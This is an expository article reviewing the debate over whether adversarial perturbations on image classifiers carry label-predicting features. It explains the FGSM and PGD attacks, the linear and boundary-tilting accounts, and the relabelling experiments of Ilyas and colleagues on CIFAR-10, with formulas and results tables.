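# Do adversarial perturbations carry features that generalise? The fast gradient sign method and the non-robust features debate

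## Adversarial perturbations and the meanings of "generalise"

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model answer wrongly. Most of the research concerns photographs. An attacker changes the pixel values of a correctly classified image by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the model then gives it a different label, often with high confidence. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect. Researchers have known of the problem in deep neural networks since 2013, but they still disagree about what the perturbation adds to the image. Some hold that it adds a real statistical signal, invisible to people, that is associated with the wrong class, while others hold that it exploits a quirk of one trained network and has little to do with the classes. Others take positions in between. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers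 use "generalise" in at least four senses.

### What a perturbation may change

An image classifier is a function that takes pixel values and returns a probability for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the function's weights, a large set of numbers that determine its output. Many of the experiments in this debate use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats, frogs and ships, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier's input is a list of 3,072 numbers.

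Training also needs a loss, a single number that is large when the answer is bad. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss changes as each number it depends on changes. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value in the image, showing whether a slight increase in that value would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.

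Without a limit, an attacker could paste in another picture, so researchers cap the size of the change and write the cap as ε (epsilon). The L-infinity limit caps the largest change to any single value in the picture. The L2 limit caps the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For CIFAR-10, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of models that resist attack, uses an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and an L2 limit of 0.5. Both are small enough that the picture's true label should stay the same.

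Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets each value change by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values may change that much at once. The L2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes. A limit of 0.5 allows a change of half the full range in one value, or of about 2.3 levels in every value. Changing every value by eight levels gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times that limit, so results under the two limits are not interchangeable.

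### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the altered image x′ in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its true label, θ the model's weights, L the loss and ∇ₓ L the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in that gradient, +1 or −1. Every colour value with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss, however small or large its gradient. The method takes little compute because it needs only one gradient computation per image. It is also effective against undefended models. On CIFAR-10, Goodfellow and colleagues drove a convolutional network to an error rate of 87.15%, and the network gave its wrong answers an average probability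 of 96.6%. (They used ε = 0.1 on rescaled pixel values, so the figure does not translate directly to 8/255.) They attribute the errors to many tiny changes adding up in a model that behaves almost linearly.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the same move in smaller steps and computes a fresh gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the size of one step, and Π is the projection, which pulls any value more than ε from the original back to the limit. For training on CIFAR-10, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a version of the attack that starts from a random point within the limit and takes seven steps of two levels each, with ε at eight levels. Seven such steps could move a value 14 levels, so the projection is needed to keep it within the limit. *Adversarial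 Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) calls nearly the same loop the "basic iterative method", a name still used in the literature. PGD usually finds more damaging perturbations than FGSM because the gradient changes along the way, while FGSM moves the whole distance in the direction computed at the start.

Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which push the image away from its true label without specifying which wrong class it should end up in. A targeted attack picks a destination class t and lowers the loss for that class, so t replaces y in the formulas and the plus sign becomes a minus. With only two classes, the two attacks take the same FGSM step, because making "dog" less probable makes "cat" more probable. With ten classes, the steps can differ. This matters for experiments on what a perturbation contains, because a targeted attack lets the experimenter choose the class whose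 signal the perturbation might carry and then check for that signal.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and transfer

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the limit. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and report the accuracy that remains. This figure is an upper bound, since a better attack might cause more misclassifications, and it means little unless the attack is reported too.

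The main method for raising robust accuracy is adversarial training, which perturbs the images against the current model at each training step, keeps their true labels, and trains the model on the result. Mądry and colleagues did this with PGD on CIFAR-10. Their network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, against 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, a difference due entirely to the choice of attack. Scores have risen since, but robust models still have lower clean accuracy than the best models trained without adversarial training. The most robust CIFAR-10 model surveyed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255, while the best model without adversarial training reaches 99.5% clean accuracy.

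The victim model is the one whose gradients are used to compute a perturbation. The perturbation transfers if it also causes a different model to misclassify. How well it transfers depends on both models. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM images built on an independently trained copy of their robust network reduced the original network's accuracy from 87.3% to 67.0%, while images built on a copy with ordinary training reduced it only to 85.6%.

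Early work on adversarial perturbations already showed that they could transfer from one network to another. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that, for every image and network they tried, they could find an imperceptible perturbation that caused an error. They searched for the smallest change, measured by L2 norm, that would move an image to a chosen class, then tested the altered images on other networks. In one test, they split the training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into two halves with no images in common and trained networks on each. Perturbations built on one network caused a 5.9% error rate in a network of the same design trained on the other half, compared with 2.4% for Gaussian noise of about the same size. This effect was weak, but when they enlarged the perturbations by roughly two thirds, the second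 network's error rate rose to 43%, while noise of the matching size still caused only 2.7%.

### Four questions in one word

Szegedy and colleagues called these results "cross model generalization" and "cross training-set generalization". A year later Goodfellow and colleagues also wrote of the generalisation of adversarial examples across architectures and training sets. In the rest of machine learning the word means something else. A model generalises, in the textbook sense that Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, set out, when its expected loss over the whole data distribution is low, and not merely its loss on the training examples. Whether a perturbation fools a second network and whether a pattern helps to classify new photographs are different matters, and the debate has added two more. For any pattern that a perturbation puts into an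 image, one can ask:

1. Does the pattern predict labels on clean images that played no part in training?
2. Does it affect models other than the victim?
3. Is it useful to models trained with a different objective, for example to fill in missing patches of an image instead of naming its class?
4. Does it still predict labels when an attacker is working against it?

Only one of these answers implies another. A pattern that predicts labels under attack must also predict them on clean images, because an attacker may leave the image unchanged. The reverse does not hold, as an invented example shows.

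Suppose that every dog photograph in a dataset comes from one animal shelter and every cat photograph from another. Each shelter's camera leaves the same speckle on every picture, too faint to see. The dog camera raises half of the colour values by two levels and lowers the other half by two, in a fixed pattern, and the cat camera does the reverse. Suppose also that the contents of the photographs average out when a model adds up the speckle. A model that measures only the speckle gets +2 for dogs and −2 for cats. It classifies every new photograph from these shelters correctly, so the speckle passes the test of clean prediction.

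An attacker who runs FGSM against this model with ε at eight levels moves each colour value in a dog photograph eight levels against the dog speckle. The reading falls from +2 to −6, and the model classifies the photograph as a cat. The same attack makes it classify every cat as a dog, so its robust accuracy is zero. A feature such as ear shape would have survived, because moving each value by eight levels is not enough to change the shape of an ear. The perturbation is also meaningful, since it gives the dog photograph the pattern that marks real cat photographs, three times as strong as in any of them.

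Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) built their theory on this possibility in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the true label, and robustly useful if the correlation holds under the worst perturbation within the limit. A non-robust feature, like the speckle, is useful but not robustly useful. In their theory, adversarial examples transfer because two models trained on similar data tend to learn the same features, so a perturbation that flips one of those features will mislead both.

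That would link transfer to clean prediction, but the link is empirical, not logical. A model that had learned only ear shapes would not respond to the speckle, however well the speckle predicts labels. Two networks with the same architecture might also share a weakness that comes from the architecture and carries no information about cats or dogs. In practice, the two properties seem to go together. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment with perturbations built not to transfer, and confirmed that a new model learns little about clean images from them. Its measure of transfer compares copies of one architecture that differ only in their random starting weights, so it cannot rule out a shared weakness that comes from the architecture.

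The question about other training objectives comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They point to backdoors, which are meaningless marks that someone plants in the training images of one class. A classifier will use such a mark to predict labels wherever it appears, yet few people would say that the mark captures anything about the objects in the pictures. Li and colleagues therefore count a feature as truly useful only if it supports good representations under several kinds of training, including kinds that use no labels. This standard is stricter than Ilyas and colleagues' definition. It is reasonable if the aim is to find out what images contain, but not very relevant to explaining why an ordinary classifier fails.

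The disputed claim is that adversarial perturbations inject patterns that models use but that do not generalise. If "generalise" means to keep predicting labels under attack, the claim is close to true by definition, because a successful perturbation overturns whatever the model was relying on. If it means to affect other models, the claim has been known to be false as a general statement since 2013, and only the amount of transfer is still open. The experiments by Li and colleagues favour the claim under their own standard.

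The claim is hardest to settle when "generalise" means predicting the labels of clean images. Ilyas and colleagues assert the opposite of the claim, calling adversarial vulnerability "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features in the data". But they allow for exceptions, citing adversarial examples built by the researcher Preetum Nakkiran from which a new model cannot learn to classify clean images. Both kinds of perturbation therefore exist, and Crawford and colleagues suspect that they lie on a continuous spectrum. Researchers still dispute how much label-predicting signal the perturbations from a standard attack such as FGSM or PGD contain.

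## The linear account: many tiny changes adding up

FGSM grew out of a theory that has little to do with signal in the data. When Szegedy and colleagues first reported adversarial perturbations, they suspected that the high non-linearity of deep networks caused them. They pictured the misclassified images as tiny pockets in the space of all possible images, spread like the rational numbers among the reals, so that there is one close to every point but a test set almost never hits one. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite, that networks are too linear. When a linear function has thousands of inputs, changing each one a little can change the output a lot.

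### How the shift grows with dimension

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. The sign of the total decides the class. Write w for the list of n weights, x for the image and w·x for the sum of products. If an attacker adds a perturbation η to the image, the total changes by w·η. Under an L-infinity limit no entry of η may exceed ε, so the largest possible increase comes from adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. That perturbation is ε·sign(w). Every product is then positive, and

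w·η = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn

Here ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and m is the average of those absolute values. The limit on the change to each pixel stays at ε however large the image is, while the shift in the output grows with n.

Suppose that a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights, each either +0.01 or −0.01, and that ε is 8/255. Changing one colour value by ε moves the output by only about 0.0003, but changing all of them by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, moves it by 0.96. Random noise of the same size does little damage because most of its contributions cancel. If the attacker chose the sign of each change at random, the typical shift would be about 0.017, smaller by a factor of √3072, or about 55.

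Goodfellow and colleagues start from the fact that an 8-bit image file discards any difference smaller than one level, so a sensible classifier should not respond to changes that small. A linear classifier does respond, because it adds up their effects across the whole image. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking picture. A linear model responds only to the part of the image that aligns with its weights, even when the rest of the picture is far stronger. A perturbation that aligns exactly with the weights can therefore determine the output while remaining invisible to a person.

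### Where one step is exact

Logistic regression is a linear classifier that converts its output into a probability. With labels y = +1 and y = −1, its loss on one image is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence.

The gradient of this loss with respect to the image always points along −y·w. Its length varies from image to image, but its signs never change as the attacker moves. A single FGSM step therefore reaches the worst point that the limit allows, and PGD could only arrive at the same place. Substituting the perturbed image into the loss gives

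log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

Training logistic regression on FGSM images amounts to subtracting ε‖w‖₁ from every margin. The formula in the paper is correct only for y = +1, whereas this one covers both labels. An attack succeeds exactly when the image's margin is smaller than ε‖w‖₁.

The subtraction resembles L1 weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small by adding a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Because weight decay adds its term to the loss instead of subtracting it from the margin, it penalises large weights however well the model does, whereas the adversarial term nearly vanishes once the margins are comfortably larger than ε‖w‖₁. If the model cannot reach such margins, adversarial training just makes it fit worse. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results when they trained a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, on FGSM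 images with ε = 0.25. When they applied L1 weight decay to the first layer of such a network, a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the training error above 5%.

### The evidence from 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% on images perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.25. This ε is a quarter of the full pixel range, and the change is plainly visible. They defend the choice by arguing that MNIST pixels encode little more than ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the altered digits.

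Extending the argument to deep networks requires another assumption, since a network with several layers is not a linear function. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that engineers build networks to be nearly linear because this makes them easy to train. The common ReLU unit, for example, passes positive inputs through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the loss is close to linear around an image, the sign of its gradient can replace sign(w), which gives FGSM. The paper takes the success of such a crude method as evidence for the theory.

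| Model and data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear, ten classes), MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| The same, trained with random ±ε noise | 0.25 | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| The same, trained with uniform noise up to ε | 0.25 | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Maxout network trained on FGSM images, MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
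| Radial basis function network, MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The FGSM-trained network learned from an equal mixture of clean and perturbed images. Its error on clean images also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger version averaged 0.782%. The two control networks, trained with random noise of the same maximum size, gained almost no protection, as the theory predicts, because random signs rarely line up with the weights. The 17.9% error rate applies only to FGSM attacks, and later work found that stronger attacks often defeat networks trained this way.

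The radial basis function (RBF) network is the least linear model in the table. Its units respond strongly only to images close to a stored template. It made many mistakes under attack, but with very little confidence. A linear model's output, by contrast, keeps growing as an image moves further in the direction of the weights, even where there are no real images. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with images of Gaussian noise. An ordinary maxout network gave more than 50% probability to some digit on 98.35% of them, softmax regression did so on 59.8%, and the RBF network never did.

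In this context, they said that classifiers have built a "Potemkin village", a façade that convinces only from the expected viewpoint. They meant that models do well on naturally occurring images without learning the concepts that determine the labels. This claim is weaker than it may sound, because a model can lack the concept of a cat and still rely on patterns that reliably accompany cats in photographs, as the speckle classifier does in the example of the two animal shelters.

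### Why the same perturbation fools other models

Goodfellow and colleagues thought transfer was the strongest argument against rare pockets. If misclassified points were scattered finely through the space, there would be no reason to expect two networks with different weights to share them. On the linear account, the direction of the perturbation is what matters, and any η works if it has a positive dot product with the loss gradient and is large enough. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST image along the FGSM direction, the network's class scores changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε.

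They also tested whether the weakness was specific to individual networks. Twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds voted on FGSM images. The error rate was 91.1% when the attack used the gradient of the whole ensemble, and still 87.9% when it used the gradient of a single member. The perturbations therefore did not depend on one set of starting weights, though all twelve networks shared an architecture and a training set.

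Different models also tend to give the same wrong answer, which a shared direction alone does not explain. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. To check, they generated adversarial images using a maxout network and tested softmax regression and an RBF network on them. When both models were wrong, softmax regression predicted the same class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Both rates are well above chance, since there were nine possible wrong digits. They concluded that linear behaviour causes a significant share of transfer, but not all of it.

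Goodfellow and colleagues say that a linear classifier learns similar weights from different subsets of the data because machine-learning algorithms can generalise. If that is right, the weights are stable because they reflect regularities in the data, and a perturbation that copies the signs of the weights would copy some of those regularities too. Goodfellow and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it is not far from the view that perturbations carry real features.

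However, the derivation of εmn doesn't require the weights to track real signal, because the formula depends on their size and not on where they came from. If one classifier has weights that track a real difference between cats and dogs, and another has weights of the same sizes with random signs, an attacker can shift both outputs by the same amount. The same point applies to deep networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a gradient-based attack succeeds on fully connected networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about any class. Linearity explains how a small change to the input becomes a large change in the output, but only experiments on the perturbations themselves can show whether a trained network's weights track real signal.

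### Linear models without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, dispute the account even for linear models. They point out that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions, the perturbation's effect, w·η, and the original output, w·x, both grow in proportion to the number of pixels, so the relative effect stays constant.

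Tanay and Griffin tested this on MNIST 3s and 7s with a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to leave a wide gap between its boundary and the training images. They trained it once on the usual 28 by 28 pixel images and once on versions enlarged to 200 by 200, which have about 51 times as many inputs. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, they needed perturbations with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra dimensions gave the attacker no advantage.

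The result is sound, but enlargement is a special case. Each new pixel in an enlarged digit repeats its neighbours, so the evidence for the right answer grows as fast as the change an attacker can make to the output. With random weights, the evidence grows more slowly. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) builds on the observation that a linear function with a random direction in many dimensions gives an output far smaller than the lengths of w and x would allow, because the products of weights and pixel values mostly cancel. In that case w·x grows only with √n, and the attacker's εmn soon exceeds it. High dimension therefore helps the attacker only to the extent that the image's own contributions cancel, and we can't determine from the formula alone how far they do so in a trained network.

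Tanay and Griffin's second, simpler counterexample uses two classes of 100-by-100 images. The left half of every image is random pixels, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class gave weights near zero to the left half and near one to the right half. ‖w‖₁ is therefore about 5,000 and the margin about 2,500, so an attacker needs ε = 0.5 to reach the boundary. That turns the whole right half mid-grey, and a person would then also call the image halfway between the classes. The model is linear and has 10,000 inputs, yet it has no adversarial examples.

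They also doubt that the MNIST results belong to the same phenomenon as the failures of deep networks. In Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known demonstration, FGSM changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on photographs, with an ε of just 0.007, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, but the linear model's perturbations were easy to see. Tanay and Griffin found that the 3-versus-7 classifier's weights look like the average 3 minus the average 7, although Goodfellow and colleagues had written that the perturbation bears no recognisable relation to those digits. So this classifier's weights do track real signal, and the perturbation adds a faint average of the other digit.

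### Boundary tilting

Their own explanation starts from the fact that real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearer average has a boundary midway between the two averages, as far from both as possible. Giving a large weight to some pattern that is almost the same in every real image tilts that boundary. The classifier's answers on real images barely change, because the pattern barely varies among them. But an attacker can vary the pattern, and a small change is now enough to move an image across the boundary.

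Tanay and Griffin work this out for normally distributed data. If the variance is 1 along the original direction and one millionth along the tilting direction, tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data. If the original direction is also the line joining the two averages, the same tilt reduces the distance from each average to the boundary from 99% of its maximum to 16%, a change that accuracy on clean images does not reflect.

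Overfitting can produce such a tilt. With 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem replaced by pure noise, an SVM that tolerated some training errors stayed within 3 degrees of the untilted direction. When the SVM had to fit every image, it tilted by 87 degrees, and barely perceptible, noise-like perturbations fooled it. On MNIST, the tilt ranged from about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation (the penalty that discourages overfitting) to 83 degrees with the weakest, and test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation.

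Some tilting improves accuracy, and the resulting perturbations exploit patterns that help to separate the classes. Further tilting only fits accidents of the training set and produces largely meaningless perturbations. Tanay and Griffin guess that deep networks have the meaningless kind, mainly because their perturbations look similar to it. This is weak evidence, and the transfer of perturbations between networks counts against their guess, since networks trained on different images should not overfit in the same way. Tanay and Griffin also concede that their remedy works only when the regularisation acts directly on pixel values, and that nobody knew how to regularise deep networks effectively. As *The Dimpled Manifold Model* notes, their mathematics covers only the linear case.

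Related geometric ideas have lasted longer. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) emphasises the number of directions that lead away from the region where real images lie, rather than the number of pixels as such. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt along low-variance directions.

Boundary tilting shows that linearity and high dimension are not sufficient to produce adversarial examples. A tilted linear classifier still fails because many small changes add up, and boundary tilting adds to this explanation by showing how margins can become small relative to ε‖w‖₁ while accuracy stays high.

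### Counting linear regions

A more direct challenge to the linear account is that trained networks may not be linear over the relevant inputs. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and within each region the same units are active and the network is exactly linear. At a border between regions, some unit switches on or off and the slope changes. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed a method that finds every border along a straight line between two images.

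Sotoudeh and Thakur applied it to the line from a test image to its FGSM version, and to lines in random directions from the same image. If networks were strictly linear, the image and its FGSM version would share one region, but the lines crossed many. On CIFAR-10, with ordinarily trained networks, the FGSM line crossed a median of 1.78 times as many regions per unit of length as the random line (interquartile range 1.60 to 2.02). On MNIST the median was 1.36. The networks were thus less linear along FGSM directions than along random ones, and they concluded that they had falsified the theory's basic assumption.

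The count refutes the strict version, but a looser one needs only a roughly constant slope. A function can have thousands of short linear pieces and still be nearly linear overall. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* proves this for networks with random weights. Their gradients can change abruptly from point to point, yet the function is close to linear over a relatively large ball around the input. Training may destroy that property, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each region along the way, and found an average relative error above 250%.

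This number is more damaging to the linear account, but it does not measure quite what FGSM depends on, because a gradient can change greatly across 3,072 directions while the loss keeps rising along the one the attacker chose. The attacks themselves also give evidence of curvature. If the loss were linear throughout the permitted range, FGSM and PGD would finish at the same point, but PGD usually does more damage, as it did to Mądry and colleagues' robust network. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) treats this gap as the main difficulty for the linear account. A weaker version of the account survives, in which the loss around an image is usually linear enough for one step to fool an undefended network, but not for that step to be the best one.

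On CIFAR-10, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that robust networks were more linear than ordinary ones, although Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped that less linear models would resist attack. At the median, FGSM lines crossed 1.48 times as many linear regions in ordinary networks as in PGD-trained networks, and 3.37 times as many as in networks trained with DiffAI, a method that trains on computed bounds for the worst case within the perturbation limit. On MNIST, the lines crossed slightly more regions in the PGD-trained networks than in the ordinary ones. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a study of how to alter images so that models cannot learn from them, measures linearity by the drop in accuracy under FGSM. By that measure, robust networks are less linear than ordinary ones, the opposite of the region-count result on CIFAR-10.

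The two measures disagree because one depends mainly on how steep a function is, and the other on how often its slope changes. The derivation of εmn requires a slope that is both steady and steep. When a function is straight but nearly flat, m is small, and the output hardly changes even if the attacker changes every pixel by ε.

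## The feature account: perturbations carry signal that predicts labels

The linear account leaves open whether a trained network's weights track real signal. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues at MIT tested this by using perturbed images as training data. They reasoned that if the change that makes one network classify an image as a dog contains some of what sets real dogs apart, a second network should be able to learn to recognise dogs from that change. They trained the second network on images whose labels nearly all looked wrong to a person, and it still classified ordinary photographs far better than chance.

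"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" starts from the fact that ordinary training aims only at accuracy, so a classifier will use any pattern that improves it. A tail or a pair of ears has no advantage over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well. People decide separately which changes to a picture should not matter, and ε is one way to express that decision. For this reason, Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples "a fundamentally human phenomenon". They also conclude that interpretability research cannot produce explanations that are both faithful to a model and meaningful to people as long as the model relies on patterns people cannot see.

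### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The formal definitions cover two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, for example a score for how furry an animal is. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature to have mean zero and variance one over the data, so that multiplying a feature by ten does not make it look ten times as useful. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

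E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

Here E is the average over the data distribution, so the left side is the correlation between the feature and the true label. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ within the limit:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test with a ρ well above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0, which means an attacker can make its average correlation with the label negative.

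In the two-shelter example, with equal numbers of dogs and cats, rescaling turns the speckle readings of +2 and −2 into +1 and −1, so the correlation with the label is 1, the highest possible. The eight-level attack shifts the rescaled reading by 4, so the correlation under attack is 1 − 4 = −3.

Gabriel Goh, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote two comments on this work. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, splits the attacked correlation of any linear feature into two parts. Let f(x) = a·x/σ, where a is a list of weights and σ is the standard deviation of a·x over the data. Under an L-infinity limit,

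E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε‖a‖₁/σ

The second part is the linear account's ε‖w‖₁ divided by σ, and it can be large even when the weights are random. The first part measures signal, and the two accounts disagree about this part, specifically whether the features that attackers exploit in trained networks have a correlation with the label clearly above zero.

Ordinary training takes no account of the second part. Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as a weighted sum of features plus a constant b, and take the simplest loss that falls as the sum agrees better with the label:

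loss = −E[ y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x)) ] = −b·E[y] − Σ w_f · E[ y · f(x) ]

This loss depends on each feature only through the feature's correlation with the label on clean images. If the speckle and ear shape are equally useful, training does not favour ear shape. Cross-entropy is more complicated, but it also depends only on the model's performance on the clean training images. In adversarial training, by contrast, a feature that the attacker can reverse increases the loss.

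### A training set built from a robust model

If the feature account is right, ordinary training on images that contain only robust features should produce a robust classifier. Nobody can edit the features of a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust model to select the robust ones.

They first trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, by adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit of 0.5. The network's second-to-last layer turns an image x into a list of numbers g(x). The last layer is a linear classifier on that list, so the entries of g(x) are exactly the features the robust model uses. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and altered it over 1,000 gradient steps until its list of numbers was close to g(x), with no limit on how far the pixels could move. They gave the altered image the label of x and added it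 to a new training set.

They chose the starting image at random, so the features in it that the robust model ignores should be unrelated to the new label. This assumes that the 1,000 steps leave those features unchanged, which they could not check. As a control, they built a second set in the same way from an ordinary, non-robust network. They then trained new networks on each set without adversarial training.

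| Training set | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, L2 limit 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Built from the robust model | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Same, starting from noise | Ordinary | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
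| Built from the ordinary model | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Same, starting from noise | Ordinary | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

A network trained normally on the "robust" set kept about 48% accuracy under the weaker attack, compared with 4.49% for one trained normally on the original images and 82.48% for one trained adversarially. The 48% figure changed little when Ilyas and colleagues attacked with as many as 2,500 PGD steps and with a different loss function. Part of the gap to adversarial training is overfitting, since the network had 77.33% accuracy under attack on its own training images but 62.49% on unseen images built the same way. The further drop to about 48% comes from the difference between constructed and real images. Later retests found much less robustness, such as the 2.0% that Crawford and colleagues measured under an L-infinity attack of 8/255.

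The images in the control set mostly still look like their random starting images, so a person would call most of them mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on them classified 87.68% of clean test images correctly, though it had no robustness. Networks with other architectures learned equally well from both sets, so the images do not merely encode the weights of the model that produced them.

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a reply by the same six researchers to their critics, uses the robust set to argue against any theory that attributes adversarial fragility to a single part of training. The same architecture and algorithm produced a fragile network on one dataset and a partly robust one on another, so neither the architecture nor the algorithm can be the whole cause. This counts against the linear account as a complete explanation, because a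 ReLU network is piecewise linear whatever images it is trained on. It is less clear that the cause lies in the photographs themselves, because an adversarially trained model selected the features that the new network learned from.

### The relabelling test

The second construction is more direct, because the perturbations are the kind that attackers really use. It has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images. This is the victim model.
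2. Choose a target class t for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that depends on the true class.
3. Perturb the image with targeted PGD until the victim model answers t, and give the image the label t.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the relabelled images, then test it on ordinary test images with their true labels.

For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues used 100 PGD steps with an L2 limit of 0.5, so the altered images are almost indistinguishable from the originals. They repeated the test with an L2 limit of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs that they grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

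| Training images and labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, a photograph of a cat is as likely to have the label "ship" as the label "frog". The visible content of the picture therefore barely helps predict the new label, and a network can do well on the training set only by detecting the perturbations. If the perturbations reflected only quirks of the victim model, the new network would learn those quirks and classify clean photographs with about 10% accuracy, the rate for guessing among ten classes.

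The fixed rule moves every class to the next one in CIFAR-10's numbering, so every cat becomes a "deer", every deer a "dog" and every dog a "frog". This is a harder test, because a network that learned to answer "deer" whenever it saw a cat, and likewise for the other classes, would make no errors on the training set but get every clean test image wrong. To score above 10%, the network has to pick up the faint deer signal in the perturbation and rely on it over the visible cat.

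The new network classified 43.7% of the test images correctly. Ilyas and colleagues also found that for 16.2% of the images it gave the answer that the visible content had taught, such as "deer" for a real cat. If its errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, that answer would have come up only about 6% of the time. The visible content therefore did mislead the network, but the perturbations had more influence.

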